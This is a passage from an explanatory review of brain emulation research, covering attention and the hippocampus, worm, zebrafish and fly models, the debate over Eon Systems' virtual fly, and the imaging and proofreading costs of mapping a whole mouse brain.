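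In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues obtained grids with several spacings from a network without simulated place cells. They trained it to meet the goals of a good code for position, such as giving distant places clearly different patterns of activity. The network again depended on a theory from neuroscience, but one about the purpose of the code rather than the shape of the cells.

### Transformers and the hippocampus

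In 2022, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens compared transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with the hippocampus. Besides looking for similar activity, they compared the equations of a transformer with those of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus that Whittington, Behrens and colleagues had published in 2020.

The comparison rests on attention, the component that lets a transformer use earlier parts of its input. For each earlier item i, the network stores a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are both lists of numbers. To retrieve something, it compares a query q with all the keys and adds up the values, with more weight on those whose keys match better:

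output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

If the query matches three keys with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output is mostly the first value.

A simple memory based on Hebb's rule does something similar. To store an item, it strengthens the synapses between neurons that are active for the key and neurons that are active for the value. After several items, the synapses hold the sum M = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. When a query activates the key neurons, the value neurons receive

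Mq = Σ (kᵢ·q) vᵢ

which is also a sum of the stored values, weighted by how well each key matches. In the example, the weights are in the proportion 3 to 1 to 0, or 0.75, 0.25 and 0 after scaling. Attention differs mainly in using an exponential function, which favours the best match more strongly.

Whittington and colleagues trained a modified transformer to move around a set of linked places, each with its own object, and to predict which object would come next. The keys and queries represented places, and the values represented objects. The network updated its representation of its position with each move, as in path integration, so it could predict the object at a place it had already visited even when it returned by a new route. After training, some of the units that represented position were active in grid-like patterns across the places, and units that represented single memories behaved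 like place cells. The transformer also learned much faster than an earlier model of the hippocampus.

This parallel applies less well to an ordinary language model, which gets a word's position from its place in the text instead of working it out from movements. A language model also keeps the keys and values of earlier words separate, while a Hebbian memory adds them all to the same synapses, so similar memories interfere. Whittington and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus might come closer to attention by having particular neurons for each memory, but this remains a hypothesis.

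The grid-like maps in their transformer, like those in earlier networks, may depend on details of the training. The link between the equations does not depend on those details, but it connects attention with a model of the hippocampus. Researchers still need recordings and experiments to find out how well that model describes the hippocampus itself.

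## What have attempts to emulate worms, fish and flies achieved?

Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but still no emulation of it that the field accepts. Work on zebrafish larvae and fruit flies started later and has in some ways gone further. A zebrafish larva's brain is transparent, so a microscope can record most of its neurons at once. Researchers have now mapped the connections of the fly's whole brain.

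### Forty years with a map of the worm

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues took about 15 years to make the 1986 map. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells. The slices came from five animals, including a larva and a male, so the map does not describe any single worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

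Several groups tried to use the map to build a working simulation of the worm, as Asterisk recounted in 2025. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement, and its virtual worm responded to a poke on the head. The team did not know the neurons' electrical properties and used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Many different sets of values could have produced it, so the response does not show that the team found the real worm's values.

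OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate an entire worm. It has produced a virtual worm that crawls but does not find food or learn. David Dalrymple, working on a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. Dalrymple gave up the project in 2012. Both efforts lacked data on living neurons. The standard way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach a fine glass electrode to it, a method feasible for about three neurons at a time.

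More recent models use more data but are still incomplete. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons as multi-compartment models and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five of the model neurons against electrode recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms.

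Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using any wiring data. The networks could forecast a worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. The errors shrank as the training data grew, at a rate that suggests forecasts of about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested directly how well the wiring predicts the spread of signals. They bred worms whose neurons both responded to a pulse of light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron for up to half a second and used calcium imaging to see which others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 6 percent of the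 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

Signals can take many routes through a network, so Randi and colleagues compared these responses with a model built from the wiring, rather than with a list of synapses. They used synapse counts as weights, and gene activity data to decide which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory. They then stimulated each neuron in the model too.

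They measured agreement by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average response, and negative for a model that does worse than that. Suppose three neurons respond with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 3, 2 and 1. Its squared errors add up to 8, while those from predicting the average, 2, every time add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. The wiring-based model also had an R² below 0, even after Randi and colleagues scaled its predictions to fit as well as possible.

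The wiring was still informative, since neuron pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly than the rest. But many pairs joined by a direct synapse showed no reliable response, and some with no strong route between them responded clearly.

One possible reason was that the model's connections had the wrong strengths and signs. For example, a neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical but excites it with another. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections. The model then agreed better with the measurements, but still poorly.

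Some signals must therefore travel outside the mapped connections. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that could not release these chemicals normally. When they activated a neuron called RID in ordinary worms, three types of neuron responded strongly although they had no direct connection to it. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, often within seconds.

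The size of the mismatch is less certain than its existence. The worms were immobilised, and their extra genes made them far less active than normal worms even when free to move. The model relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Agreement with the wiring remained poor in the mutants, so neuropeptides cannot be the whole explanation. Neuropeptides may matter less, or act more slowly, in a larger brain, where they have further to drift. But the worm's wiring map omits a fast form of communication that an emulation would have to include.

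Randi and colleagues used these measurements to predict which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm, and the predictions were better than those made from the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons behind forward and backward crawling, and compares the model's responses to stimulation with the same measurements.

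### Forecasting activity in a fish's brain

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded 71,721 neurons, roughly 70 percent of those in the brain of one six-day-old zebrafish. They held the fish's head still for two hours and projected moving patterns beneath it. Its tail was free, and electrical signals from the tail controlled the patterns, so the fish seemed to swim through a virtual world. The microscope took 7,879 images of the whole brain, one every 0.914 seconds.

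Lueckmann and colleagues used the recording to build a forecasting benchmark. A program receives either 4 images (about 4 seconds) or 256 images (about 4 minutes) and predicts each neuron's activity in the next 32 images (about half a minute). Its score is the average size of its errors. Programs train on 70 percent of the data from eight kinds of visual scene and are then tested on later parts of the same scenes and on a ninth kind not used in training.

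Lueckmann and colleagues compared the scores with those of simple prediction rules. One rule predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. Another predicts the neuron's usual response at that point in the visual pattern, ignoring recent brain activity.

Most programs did better than these rules overall, but not always. When they had only four images and had to predict half a minute ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat the rule based on the visual pattern. With four minutes of data the programs improved, and four of the five types scored about equally well, including one that forecasts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past. Combining information from many neurons therefore brought no clear benefit. This suggests that these programs capture little of how neurons affect each other, which an emulation has to reproduce.

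The program that did best with four images works on the raw video instead of a list of neurons. Its advantage was greatest for the next image. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not improve it.

Nobody knows how much better a program could do. Synapses release their chemicals partly by chance, and the fish may have sensed smells or vibrations that the researchers did not control. The recording is also slow. Some motor neurons in zebrafish embryos spike 40 to 50 times a second, so dozens of spikes can occur between images.

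After the recording, the team imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and specialists were still proofreading the wiring when Lueckmann and colleagues published. Once they finish, researchers will be able to test whether knowing the connections improves the forecasts. No one yet has both a recording and a wiring map of nearly the whole brain of a single vertebrate.

A wiring map has already helped predict neural activity in one small circuit of the zebrafish brain. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of a larva's brainstem that holds the eyes in position, and used the roughly 75,000 synapses between them to build a simple model. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another group built simZFish, a virtual larva that uses sight to hold its place in moving water, and a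 robot version did the same in real water. But each unit in simZFish stands for a whole population of neurons, so it reproduces the behaviour without emulating the brain's individual neurons.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

The most successful model of a whole brain so far is that of Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They built it from FlyWire, a wiring map of an adult female fly's brain, in four steps:

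- They took the connections between 127,400 neurons from the map.
- They set the strength of each connection in proportion to its number of synapses.
- They made each neuron excitatory or inhibitory according to the chemical it probably releases, which software predicts from the microscope images.
- They represented every neuron by the same leaky integrate-and-fire model, with values from earlier studies of flies.

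When one neuron spikes, its effect on another is therefore

effect = sign × number of synapses × W

where the sign is +1 or −1, and W is the effect of a single synapse. If an excitatory neuron with 30 synapses on a cell and an inhibitory one with 10 spike together, the net effect is (30 − 10) × W = 20W. W is the same everywhere in the brain, and it is the only number that Shiu and colleagues had to adjust.

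The model's neurons are silent until someone activates some of them. Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side spike up to 200 times a second. Activity spread to 455 neurons, including MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube. MN9 responded more strongly on the opposite side, which fits the way a real fly bends the tube towards food. To check whether MN9's response depended on the wiring, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. The sugar-sensing neurons then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real strengths.

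They then tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding area. In living flies, they activated each type with light and watched whether the feeding tube lifted. In the model, they activated the same type and checked whether MN9 spiked.

| | Tube lifted in flies | Tube did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 spiked in the model | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But most types have no effect on the tube, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87 percent. It is much more telling that 10 of the 11 types the model picked out did lift the tube, although it missed 4 of the 14 that lifted it.

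When further experiments on taste and on how flies groom their antennae are included, 91 percent of 164 predictions matched the experimental results. The predictions were about things such as whether a type of neuron responds to sugar or whether activating it produces a movement, not about exact spike rates, which Shiu and colleagues thought the model was unlikely to predict accurately.

Some of the model's mistakes have likely explanations. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom lifts the tube in living flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. In a fly, Phantom may lift the tube by silencing Scapula, which then stops inhibiting Roundup. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

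The model also failed to predict the importance of a neuron type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. As in the worm, the missing signal probably does not appear in the wiring.

The model comes close to being a minimal brain emulation. It includes about 91 percent of the brain's neurons, which is enough to count as a whole-brain model under the 90 percent threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' preprint, but not under the 95 percent threshold in their final version. A minimal emulation must also represent the diversity of neuron types, whereas this model treats them all alike except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. Still, nobody had shown before that so little information beyond the wiring could predict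 the results of so many experiments across a whole brain.

### Training a model of the fly's visual system

Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse in the brain the same strength. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used training to find more accurate strengths. Their model covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. It uses smoothly changing voltages instead of spikes because many of these cells do not spike.

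The fly's visual system consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so a model can use the same few values in every column. Lappalainen and colleagues gave all neurons of the same type the same resting voltage and time constant, and gave all synapses from one given type to another the same strength. Their model has 1.5 million connections but only 734 adjustable parameters.

Lappalainen and colleagues set these 734 parameters by backpropagation. The model received clips from an animated film as input, and a small additional network used the model's activity to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. Training adjusted the parameters to make these estimates more accurate. This was only a way of finding plausible values, not a theory of how a fly's brain develops. The researchers used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could test the model against recordings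 from 26 earlier studies.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and concentrated on the ten that detected motion best. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction across the ten versions was correct for all 32 neuron types whose preference was already known. These versions also correctly predicted that two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion in particular directions.

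Accurate predictions required both the real wiring and training. With the real wiring but random parameters, the model still predicted most preferences for brighter or darker spots, but it did poorly on the direction of motion. When the model was trained with only a rough description of which cell types connect, its predictions were generally poor.

Unlike the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, this model has a unit for each cell, and the units are connected as the cells are. But the method suited this circuit unusually well because its columns repeat and researchers already knew what it computes. For most of the brain, they could not describe the task precisely enough to train a model on it.

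Sebastian Seung, one of the neuroscientists behind FlyWire, said in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that models like these are the start of "an entirely new field". Other neuroscientists still dispute how much wiring can reveal about function.

### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that also hopes to emulate a mouse, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, while dots representing neurons light up beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

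The 91 percent appears to come from the 2024 study, whose first author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. It is how often a brain model without a body agreed with experiments on particular neurons. An announcement published by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* put the same model's accuracy at 95 percent, which is the result for the 106 types of neuron. Eon's new step was to combine a brain model with a body, and neither figure measures how closely the resulting virtual fly behaves like a real one.

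Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more careful account. Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL had developed. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

- When the body touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
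- The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
- The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. One sets the forward speed, two steer, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
- Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into movements of the joints. The movements change what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

Eon chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and they often work in groups. Eon also added the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but called its activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. The company concluded that its results did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

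Critics objected most to how the simulated fly moves. In a living fly, the brain sends signals to the nerve cord, whose circuits coordinate the legs. FlyWire does not include the nerve cord, so Eon used the trained controllers instead. Andregg acknowledged that the body had not been scanned and that the motor neurons could not be traced. The brain model can therefore start or steer a walk, but it does not control the individual steps. Eon compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This approach is reasonable for predicting where the fly will go, but it means the lifelike leg movements in the video are not evidence about the brain model.

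The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, called this a "puppet effect" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that even random signals could make such a body behave like a fly. It also pointed out that the neurons glowing in the video belong to the visual model, while Shiu's model directs the body. A viewer could easily mistake the glowing neurons' activity for what makes the fly walk. The foundation wants developers to compare activity inside a model with recordings from real flies, for example in the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

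Realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Researchers at Janelia, a research institute in Virginia, had already made a virtual fly walk and fly without a wiring map, as the institute reported in *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*.

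The worm experiment's method differs somewhat from Eon's. The Transmitter reported that Eon, too, had used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon Systems described connections chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, told The Transmitter that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its fly was more accurate than one with a random network for a brain. Shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, would test this directly. If a virtual fly with a shuffled brain found food and groomed just as well, the wiring would not be contributing to the behaviour viewers see.

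Shiu told the same outlet that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that "embodied model" might be a better name. That name fits the evidence. Eon took a useful step by getting a published brain model to work with a published body model, but the brain model was no more complete than before and still could not learn.

### The male fly map and its video games

*See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 3 September 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google, Janelia and their partners had worked on it for about a decade, and an earlier version had been available since 2025. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to a Google statement in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. Google called it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

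This map is especially useful for emulation because it includes the nerve cord. Modellers can now follow signals from the senses through the brain to the motor neurons, without using trained controllers for the last part of that path. They still have to model the muscles and body separately.

Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, described versions that played Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. Some people thought these showed that a fly's brain was now running on a computer.

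In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with public code did not run a complete loop from the senses through the fly's wiring to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber version said it had been trained too heavily on one song and could not play others. It made little use of what was on the screen, so it had mostly memorised a sequence of moves.

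Other programmers added a flexible artificial network that learned to turn activity in the map into button presses. With enough training, such a network can find useful patterns in almost any activity, much as Brunton's did with the worm. Others used backpropagation to adjust the strengths of the map's connections to suit the game. The program then keeps the layout of the fly's wiring, but its connection strengths no longer match the fly's.

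Lappalainen and colleagues also used backpropagation on a fly's wiring, but they let it change only 734 numbers and then compared the result with recordings from real neurons. The demonstrations with games such as Doom can't be checked this way, because there is no real fly behaviour to compare them with. Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations and thought some of the experiments might lead to real science. But Mineault wrote that making an unaltered wiring map carry signals all the way from the senses to behaviour "remains a research-grade problem".

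## Why has no one mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain?

The largest piece of mouse brain with a published synapse-by-synapse map is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the whole. With enough electron microscopes, researchers could photograph an entire mouse brain within a few years. But the software that traces neurons through the images makes mistakes, and by one estimate, correcting them all by hand would take about 100,000 person-years.

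### From a brain to a wiring map

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so nearly all wiring maps come from electron microscopes.

As the animal dies, researchers pump chemicals through its brain to fix the structure in place. They then remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the membranes around cells visible under the microscope. A machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick. At 40 nanometres per slice, one centimetre of brain makes 250,000 slices.

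Some microscopes pass electrons through each slice, while others scan its surface. A third method uses an ion beam to strip 5 to 20 nanometres at a time from thicker slices, taking an image after each pass. This shows finer detail in depth but is slower. Whatever the method, a lost slice interrupts every branch that ran through it. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 paper that argues for mapping the whole brain, lists cutting without losses and evenly staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue as two of the main hurdles.

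Software then aligns the images. If one image is misaligned by the width of an axon, the next step may connect that axon to its neighbour. In that step, artificial neural networks, many of them convolutional, trace each neuron from image to image by identifying which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to the same cell. Other networks find the synapses.

Finally, people proofread the result, mainly for splits and merges. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, so the map loses every synapse beyond the break. A merge joins two neurons, so one cell appears to have the other's connections.

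### One cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that "it is no use asking for the impossible", and gave as an example a complete account of the wiring and activity in one cubic millimetre of brain (The New York Times, 2025). The same article reported that a team of more than 100 scientists had published something close to it.

For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse while it watched natural and artificial videos. The recordings took 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. The researchers then sliced and imaged the same piece of cortex, so they could match the recorded neurons to the wiring and see whether neurons that respond alike also connect to each other.

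The piece measures 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimetres, according to the project's website, MICrONS Explorer. It contains about 200,000 cells, including about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses. The piece is about 25 times as large as a fruit fly's whole brain but has slightly fewer neurons, because a mouse's neurons are much bigger.

A wiring map must show which two neurons each detected synapse joins. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axons of just over 1,700 neurons, about 1.4 percent of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this work verified more than 500,000 connections, or roughly one for every thousand detected synapses. In the largest comparable piece of human cortex, only 104 of about 16,000 neurons have been fully proofread.

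Axons take so much work because they are long, thin and heavily branched. The preprint of the mouse paper, by the MICrONS Consortium and Bodor, describes one excitatory axon that runs for 19 millimetres inside this small block and forms 1,893 synapses. If the software made only one mistake per centimetre of axon, at random places, it would have about a 15 percent chance (e^(−1.9)) of tracing this axon without a mistake. An early mistake on a main branch can misplace hundreds of synapses.

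Small blocks also cut off many axons that enter from elsewhere in the brain. Nobody can trace these axons back to their cell bodies by proofreading, because the cell bodies lie outside the block. Only a much larger map would show where their signals come from.

### An exabyte of images

Neuroscientists usually say that they need voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres to see synapses properly. At 10 nanometres, a millimetre is 100,000 voxels long, so a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. Estimates often round the volume of a mouse brain up to 500 cubic millimetres, which gives

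500 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

At two bytes per voxel, that is 10¹⁸ bytes, or 1 exabyte. (The preprint of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey misprints the number of voxels as 5 × 10¹¹, but its total of 1 exabyte is correct.) The MICrONS data support this estimate. They take up 1.6 petabytes (1.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes), and 500 times as much would be 0.8 exabytes.

The total depends heavily on voxel size. At 25 nanometres, the same brain would need only 64 petabytes, but the thinnest axons would be two voxels wide and harder to trace.

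An exabyte is a lot of data for a laboratory but not for a large technology company. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, processes more than 500 petabytes a day. A compression method from 2024 can shrink electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes. Storage alone would therefore not prevent anyone from mapping a mouse brain, but searching and analysing so much data would still be difficult.

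### How many microscopes would it take?

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but only 100 to 200 million a second on average, because operators have to change samples and carry out repairs. At the higher rate, one microscope would need

5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 79 years. Twenty microscopes would take four years, as Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, and 16 would take five.

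The survey also estimates that imaging the brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. This estimate is scaled up from a project that plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two microscopes. But at that rate, a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would need 100 microscopes, and even one of 440 cubic millimetres would need 88. The survey's figure would follow if the project had only one microscope.

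The figures of 16 and 100 differ because the smaller project won't run its microscopes at full speed for all five years. Two microscopes that averaged 200 million voxels a second could image 63 cubic millimetres in that time. The project also has to develop its methods, and a later effort could skip some of that work. A realistic number is probably between the two, depending mostly on how reliably the microscopes run.

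The most expensive microscopes cost about $10 million each, and maintaining one for three to five years costs about as much again. Buying and maintaining 16 of them for that long would cost about $320 million, and 100 would cost about $2 billion.

### Why proofreading costs more than imaging

The most widely used cost estimates come from a 2023 report for Wellcome, a British research charity. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation developing an alternative to manual proofreading, adapted them as follows.

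| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $300 million |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

Proofreading makes up about 86 percent of the total at the bottom of the range. E11 Bio's figure of more than 95 percent is true only at the top.

Other accounts of the Wellcome report give different amounts. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* puts the whole project at $10 billion, while Zanichelli and colleagues cite the report for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion". Wages could explain much of the difference. According to Wellcome's summary of the report, *Scaling up connectomics*, manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200 million hours, or nearly three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Spread over those hours, a total of $7 billion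 to $21 billion is $35 to $105 an hour. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, the same work would cost $2 billion.

The number of hours is uncertain too. An expert told Zanichelli and colleagues that correcting the local part of one pyramidal cell's axon in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours. In early work on the fly, tracing a whole neuron from scratch took about 11 hours. If each of the 8.6 million neurons in the mouse's neocortex took 40 hours, the neocortex alone would need 172,000 person-years, more than Wellcome's figure for the entire brain. But pyramidal cells are among the hardest to proofread, and the cerebellum's many tiny granule cells should take far less time.

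The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion.

### AI proofreading

The most direct way to lower the cost is to have software correct more of its own mistakes. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of joining the traced fragments. A second network, which sees a larger area, then judges which of the resulting shapes look like real neurons. The larger view helps because it can be unclear up close whether two fragments belong together, while a wrong join can produce an obvious error, such as a neuron with two cell bodies.

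Januszewski and colleagues reported that people using this system could proofread 84 times as much in the same time. If that held for the whole brain, the time to proofread a pyramidal cell would fall from 40 hours to about half an hour. The total cost of proofreading would fall from between $7 billion and $21 billion to between $83 million and $250 million, which is no more than the cost of imaging.

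This is the strongest reason to think that the 2023 estimates are now too high. But the result comes from unusually good images, made with an ion beam and a multi-beam microscope. Older images have more defects, such as missing slices, which cause many of the errors that people have to correct. A whole brain also contains many types of neuron and long bundles of axons that a small test block lacks. Other improvements have been smaller. In a block of hippocampus measuring 1 by 1 by 0.1 millimetres, better images and software made proofreading about five times as efficient, which would cut the cost of proofreading a pyramidal cell's axon from $400 to about $80.

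### Expansion microscopy

Researchers can also enlarge the brain tissue instead of using a more powerful microscope. In expansion microscopy, they embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. If the tissue becomes 16 times as long in each direction, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

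In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used this method, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons densely in the mouse cortex. They stained all proteins to reveal the cells' shapes and used the same kind of tracing software as electron microscopists. Their accuracy was comparable to that of electron microscopy. They could also label particular molecules in the same tissue to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and to locate gap junctions, which are hard to find in electron microscope images.

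Tavakoli and colleagues imaged only about 0.001 cubic millimetres, which took 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need around 370 years to image 500 cubic millimetres. But they used a standard light microscope, which is much cheaper than a multi-beam electron microscope, and faster designs exist. One of them, ExA-SPIM, can image an entire expanded mouse brain in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution of hundreds of nanometres is far too coarse to trace every neuron.

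Size is a problem for the gel as well. Expanding tissue 16-fold in length increases its volume 4,096-fold, so a mouse brain would swell to about 1.8 litres. Laboratories usually expand slices less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, and to map a whole brain they would have to match the slices up again afterwards. One project listed by HigherGov, which tracks US government grants, aims to show that 16-fold expansion can work on pieces larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the current size limit.

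### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, is meant to reduce the effect of tracing errors. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins to the brain, and each neuron produces its own combination of them. They expand the tissue fivefold and stain it in several rounds to see which proteins each traced fragment of a neuron contains. If two fragments have the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing.

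If each protein is either present or absent, 18 proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. In a block with 1,000 neurons and equally common combinations, only about one neuron in 260 would share its barcode with another. In a whole mouse brain, about 267 neurons would share each barcode, so the software would also have to consider where the fragments are. With 25 proteins, only about two neurons would share each barcode.

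E11 Bio has demonstrated PRISM on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, where it made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. PRISM could also join fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, far wider than software can bridge using shape alone.

The harder problem is getting a barcode into every neuron. One of the better viruses injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells, and neurons without a barcode still need ordinary tracing and proofreading. The barcode proteins must also spread evenly within each neuron, or a distant part of the axon will appear to have a different barcode from the cell body.

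### X-rays

X-rays penetrate tissue several millimetres thick, so researchers could avoid most of the slicing. In 2020 Aaron Kuan and colleagues imaged blocks of 0.06 cubic millimetres at a resolution just below 100 nanometres, which is enough to follow many of the larger branches but not to see most synapses clearly. In 2023 Carles Bosch and colleagues saw individual synapses with X-rays at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, using frozen samples in a resin that resists radiation.

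Nobody has yet imaged a large volume at that resolution. Finer detail requires more radiation, which damages the tissue. The work also needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and many more researchers apply for time on these machines than can get it. Imaging a whole brain this way would require much better detectors too.

The table compares the largest volumes demonstrated so far.

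| Method | Volume (mm³) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 1 | Proofreading |
| X-rays, just below 100 nanometres | 0.06 | Too coarse for most synapses |
| PRISM | 0.01 | Getting barcodes into every neuron |
| LICONN | 0.001 | Speed and expanding large pieces |

Electron microscopy is therefore the only method close to working at the scale the next projects need. The other methods could still become important, especially LICONN and PRISM, which show which molecules a synapse contains as well as where it is.

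### The ten-cubic-millimetre projects

The next step is a map ten times the size of the MICrONS map. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year programme with a planned budget of $150 million for 11 projects. Two of them aim to image about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with electron microscopes.

A team led by Harvard, with Google, Princeton and others, chose to map the hippocampal formation, which includes the hippocampus. The team uses a multi-beam microscope and an ion beam, the combination that suited PATHFINDER, and Google expects about 25 petabytes of data. The Allen Institute's team chose parts of a circuit that links the cortex with deeper regions. According to a grant summary published by AI Analytics, it also plans to develop a standard method for staining a whole mouse brain and to automate the slicing.

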